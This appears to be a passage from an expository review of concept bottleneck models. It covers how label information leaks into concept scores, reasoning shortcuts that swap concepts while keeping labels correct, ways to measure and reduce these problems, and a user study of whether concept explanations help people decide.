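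*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this kind of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, ĉ the score, c its yes-or-no value, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example, c leaves one full bit of uncertainty about the rating and ĉ removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. No score could leak more about a two-way label.

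Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced the effect with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The data contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were always false and their true values could give no better than 50% accuracy. The researchers first trained the concept encoder without the odd–even labels. A second network, then trained to predict those labels from the encoder's scores, was right 69% of the time.

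Training the concepts first removes the pressure to encode the label, but it doesn't prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", so it also reveals something about where the image lies among the other digits. The direction in which the images varied most alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy, and both concept scores correlated with that direction. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same mechanism geometrically. The encoder projects the data onto a few directions, which preserves some of the data's structure.

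When a concept is missing, joint training can put information about it into the scores for the other concepts. In another experiment, the label was true if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the model had only two of the concepts. Predicting the label from the true values of those two gave an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept scores could predict the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabeled slot for the missing concept didn't help much, because the slot didn't reliably learn that concept and sometimes contained parts of the other two.

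### Measuring leakage

Ordinary accuracy figures do not always reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with similar accuracy on both labels and concepts but different amounts of leakage. They propose two scores to measure it. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept contains about the label, compared with the concept's true value. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that predicted concepts contain about each other.

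*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies both scores to four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck had a concepts-task score of 0.052, concept embeddings 0.098, and a probabilistic version of the bottleneck 0.108. A model called ECBM scored only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so there is little reason for its concepts to leak. A low leakage score is therefore good evidence only when the model predicts the label from its concepts alone.

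The measure in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares two simple classifiers, one trained on true concept values and the other on predicted ones. Both start with the concept least related to the label and receive the others one at a time. If the classifier trained on predicted values does better early on, the predicted values of the seemingly irrelevant concepts must contain information about the label. In the four reviews above, the gap would appear as soon as the classifiers received the concept "noisy".

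A harsher test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* retrains each model after shuffling the concept labels among the examples. The labels keep their frequencies but no longer describe their images, so a model that still predicts well must be getting its information some other way. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. A "label-free" model, which learns concept scores without human concept labels, leaked strongly because its final layer could predict the class from their exact values. Sun and colleagues' text classifier also learns from similarity scores, so it would be a good candidate for this test. The leakage results here all come from images or artificial data.

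### Right labels from the wrong concepts

A leaking concept may still roughly mean what its name suggests. In a reasoning shortcut, the meaning itself is wrong, and the labels come out right anyway. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, studied systems in which people fix the rule and the network has to work out the concepts from the final labels. Let g be the true concept values, α(g) the values that the model reports, and β the rule. In its simplest form, α is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one combination of values and yet

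β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

Suppose the label is positive exactly when food and service are both good. A model that has swapped the two concepts gives these results:

| True food and service | Correct label | Food and service reported by the model | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, good | Positive | Good, good | Positive |
| Good, bad | Negative | Bad, good | Negative |
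| Bad, good | Negative | Good, bad | Negative |
| Bad, bad | Negative | Bad, bad | Negative |

All the labels and the rule are correct. More reviews can't expose the swap, because the table already covers every possible case. But half of the explanations are false, which becomes harmful if someone reuses the concepts. If the booking site adds a rule for takeaway that uses only "good food", it will recommend restaurants with friendly waiters and bad cooking. Marconato and colleagues give a more dangerous example, a car whose driving system confuses pedestrians with red lights. The car drives correctly because it must stop for both. But in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, the same system could fail to stop for pedestrians.

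The swap is one of 26 possible shortcuts. The model has to leave "good, good" as it is, since no other combination gives a positive label, but it can map each of the other three combinations to any of those three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments, only one of which is correct. In general, if the training data cover every combination, each label multiplies the number of assignments by M to the power M, where M is the number of combinations that lead to that label. A rule that gives a few labels to many combinations therefore allows a huge number of shortcuts.

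Networks do learn shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic systems on two tasks whose training data included every combination of concepts, and examined 30 nearly perfect models from each. All the models had learned a shortcut when the task was to say whether an odd number of three yes-or-no concepts were true. Between 83% and 100% had learned one when the task was to add two handwritten digits.

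### Which remedies work?

The same counting shows what various remedies would achieve for the restaurant rule.

| Remedy | Assignments left | Can food and service still be swapped? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | Yes |
| Require different combinations to stay distinct | 6 | Yes |
| Label the concepts in reviews with good food and bad service | 9 | No |
| Label the concepts in all reviews that are good on one point and bad on the other | 3 | No |
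| Also predict a second label that depends only on food | 4 | No |
| Compute each concept from its own part of the text | 1 | No |

The last remedy, separating the inputs, leaves only the correct assignment. In the experiments of Marconato and colleagues, it reduced the share of models with shortcuts to zero on both tasks. Reviews are harder to separate than digits, which come in separate images. A sentence such as "the soup went cold while the waiter chatted" concerns both food and service, and an encoder like BERT reads the whole review before it computes either concept.

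Separation wasn't enough when the training data left out most combinations. In one test, the systems learned addition from only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. Their F1 scores were between 85% and 99% for the sums but below 1% for the digits. No single remedy worked reliably. Labeling some of the concepts and encouraging the model to use all the digits raised the F1 for the digits to 88.0% in one system and 98.6% in another, but only to 41.5% in the third.

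Adding a second task helped more. Given three digit pairs, the systems learned almost nothing about the digits from the sums alone, but their F1 for the digits exceeded 98% when they also had to predict the products.

The most realistic test used driving scenes with 21 concepts. DeepProbLog, a system that guarantees its output obeys the rules, scored an F1 of 71.4% on the car's actions and 39.4% on the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%. Correcting the concepts can thus lower accuracy somewhat, so a developer who cares only about the final label has a reason to leave the shortcut in place.

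*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which training on labels alone is enough to learn the true concepts. The input must determine every concept, and the concepts must determine the label. When two combinations of concepts lead to different labels, the rule layer must also be less confident given a mixture of the two than given whichever one alone yields the more confident prediction. Under these conditions, if only the correct assignment of concepts fits the labels, any model that fits the labels perfectly has learned the true concepts. The theorem is useful for designing tasks, but restaurant reviews rarely meet its conditions. For example, a short wait can improve a diner's rating without changing any of CEBaB's four concepts, so those concepts don't fully determine the rating.

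A model that learns the rule as well as the concepts can go wrong in more ways. Suppose a review is positive only when food and service are both good. A model could report "good food" only when both are good, and learn the rule that a review is positive if it has "good food". It would label every review correctly, but with a misleading concept and a rule that omits service. Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut and warn that the usual remedies are weaker when the rule is also learned. Even with accurate concepts, training may not recover the correct rule.

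When concept labels are scarce, researchers can train several models and compare the concepts they predict. If one model has swapped food and service and another hasn't, their final predictions will match, but their concept predictions will differ on mixed reviews. People can then label those reviews first. Matching concept predictions are weaker evidence that the concepts are correct, since all the models may have learned the same shortcut. Ensembles of five to ten models have been large enough in practice.

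These experiments don't show how common shortcuts are in text classifiers. Most of the review classifiers learn from concept labels, and the high concept accuracy that Tan and colleagues reported makes it implausible that the concepts were swapped wholesale. The closest case in text is the version of CLMN trained without concept labels, which had accurate rules but inaccurate concepts. The 2026 overview also mentions language models that invent both the concepts and the program for solving a task, and that reach high accuracy even though the concepts don't match the input. It calls this an analog of reasoning shortcuts, with a different cause.

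### What the usual tests can prove

Concept accuracy, measured against human labels, is the most direct check on what the concepts mean. But average accuracy can be high even when two concepts are swapped. If half the reviews are mixed, meaning good on one point and bad on the other, the model with swapped concepts gets half of its concept values wrong. If only one review in ten is mixed, its concept accuracy is 90%. Researchers should therefore report accuracy for each combination of concept values as well as the average. Even perfect accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, as the noise scores showed.

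An intervention that replaces every concept with its true value tests only the rule. If the rule is fixed and correct, the label will always be correct, however bad the encoder is. Correcting one concept at a time reveals more. For a restaurant with good food and bad service, the swapped model predicts bad food and good service, and its negative label is correct. If a user corrects only the food, both concepts become good and the label changes to positive, which is incorrect.

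Full correction is a better test for leakage. When the four noise scores are replaced with their true value of 0, the predictor can't distinguish good ratings from bad ones, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses such a drop as a sign that a model relies on information outside the concept values. The absence of a drop proves little by itself, because if a model ignores its concepts, its predictions won't change after corrections either. Inserting wrong values as well would show whether the predictions respond to the concepts.

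The causal concept effect, which De Santis and colleagues reported for CEBaB, measures how much switching a concept changes the prediction on average. Suppose half of the restaurants have good food and, independently, half have good service. In a correct model, switching food from bad to good changes the label whenever the service is good, so the effect is 0.5, the same as in the swapped model. A large effect therefore shows that the prediction depends on a number, but not what that number represents. A small effect is more informative. Switching the value for food in the self-supervised R-ICEM barely changed its predictions, so they evidently depended mostly on something else.

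Testing what a concept means requires editing the text, and CEBaB's pairs of edited reviews are well suited to this. If an edit makes the waiter friendlier, the score for "good service" should rise and the score for "good food" should stay about the same. The swapped model would fail this test.

Ablation, which deletes concept values and measures how much the predictions worsen, has the same limitation as the causal effect. Deleting the noise scores would ruin the predictions for the four reviews, so noise would look essential even though it had nothing to do with the ratings. The same caution applies to the large drops in Gated Concept Adapters.

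How to interpret agreement between a rule and the output depends on how the model produces the output. If the rule computes the label, they agree by design. If a separate classifier computes the label, as in CLMN, high agreement would show that the rule predicts the label well, but not how the classifier reached it. In the Deep Concept Reasoner and related models, agreement could be perfect even if the network selects each rule to fit the label.

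Researchers could catch some of those cases by grouping texts whose rounded concept values match and counting how often the predicted labels differ within a group. If the concepts and one stable rule account for the predictions, labels should rarely differ except where rounding hides a real difference in degree. With yes-or-no values, they shouldn't differ at all. LICEM would fail this test badly on the requests in CLINC-OOS, which have far more classes than LICEM's four concepts can tell apart.

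### How defenders reply

Many researchers accept these findings and argue that better training can fix the problems. The obvious first step is to train with concept labels, which are already common in work on text. Labels rule out crude errors about what a concept means, but an expressive network can fit the labeled combinations of concepts and still get other combinations wrong. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, many of which will be rare or absent in any collection of reviews.

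Machine-made labels make it cheaper to cover more cases but add errors. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) had experts label a small part of an image dataset, then used a statistical model to extend those labels to other images that a vision-language model represented similarly. With experts labeling as little as 1% of the data, the concepts were more accurate than those from models that relied on machine labels alone. The method needs only a representation in which similar inputs lie close together, so it could plausibly work for reviews, but they didn't test it on text.

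Rounding concept values to 0 or 1 addresses leakage more directly and would remove the hidden difference between the four noise scores. With rounded concepts, Debot and colleagues' model was only about 3.5 points less accurate on CEBaB than a classifier without concepts, although its selector could still use other information from the text.

Rounding also has limits. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts can capture a good deal of information about handwritten digits. Each yes-or-no value divides the data in two, so several together can narrow an image down to a small part of the data. Mahinpei and colleagues also argue for keeping the exact scores as a diagnostic, because if they predict the label much better than the rounded ones, the concept list may be irrelevant to the task or need refinement.

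Fixing the rules prevents a network from writing a rule to fit its answer. Several systems have used fixed rules on text, including PL-Guard and the majority votes over restaurant concepts. But fixed rules don't ensure that the concepts have their intended meanings. The swapped model, for example, had a fixed and correct rule.

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that leakage is not always a fault. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model limited to an incomplete list makes mistakes it could otherwise avoid. On bird photographs, the designs that allowed the least leakage lost the most accuracy as concepts were removed. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds properly to corrections. To encourage benign leakage, training should also minimize the label error that remains after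 every concept is set to its true value.

De Santis and colleagues tried a version of this proposal on text when they used random interventions to train R-ICEM and L-ICEM. Corrections improved those models' accuracy on ordinary texts but couldn't make LICEM perform well on noisy arithmetic problems. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can make corrections much less effective on unfamiliar data.

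This is a good argument for accepting some leakage when accuracy and corrections matter most, but it is a weaker defense of the explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts, whether it leaks or not. This reply conflates two kinds of incompleteness. A strict bottleneck that has no concept for the short wait will mislabel the happy diner's review, but a reader can still see exactly how it reached the wrong label. With a leaking model, the label may be right even though the stated reason played little part in it.

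### Do the explanations help people?

Most human evaluations of textual concepts measure whether the concepts look right. Sun and colleagues collected such ratings from crowdworkers, and Feng and colleagues collected them from clinicians. These ratings don't show whether the explanations help people make better decisions.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested that directly with 705 participants in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart by features such as a striped chest. Each participant classified ten items. Some worked alone, some saw the model's label, some also saw six concepts, and some could change the concepts and see how the label changed.

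| Support | Accuracy on emails (%) | Accuracy on birds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and concepts that users could change | 83 | 83 |

The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight out of ten. Anyone who copied the model's label every time would have scored 80%, and the best groups scored only about three points higher. On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than alone, with no significant difference among the three. On birds, people who saw concepts did significantly better than those without support, but seeing only the label made no significant difference.

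Seeing the concepts seemed to help people reject the model's wrong labels. When the model misclassified an email, participants who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. The difference was barely statistically significant. An explanation ought to be most useful when the model is wrong, since a reader who notices that a listed concept, such as time pressure, is missing from the email has a reason to doubt the label.

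Being able to change the concepts had limited benefit. More than a third of participants with this option never used it. On emails, participants changed 22% of the wrong concept values and 9% of the right ones, and they were no more accurate on the emails where they made changes. Bird features were easier to judge, and participants changed 33% of the wrong values and only 5% of the right ones. Those who made at least one change during the bird task averaged 86% accuracy, significantly above the label-only group's 79%. They may have been more careful people, although leaving out participants who made no changes did not affect the result in the email study.

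Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task feels hard, the concepts are easy to verify, and people interact with them. Reviews meet these conditions only in part. Most readers feel able to judge a review themselves, and "good" service, like "time pressure", is harder to verify than a striped chest. Participants who used the interactive version also rated the model slightly lower on whether it outperforms a novice, perhaps because they had seen its concept errors.

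Both studies used a weighted sum to turn concepts into labels, so they can't show whether a logical rule would have helped more. The closest evidence for rules on text is the survey by Jain and colleagues, in which more people spotted a misleading word using a global formula than using word scores. But the participants were looking for a fault in a classifier, not classifying texts themselves.
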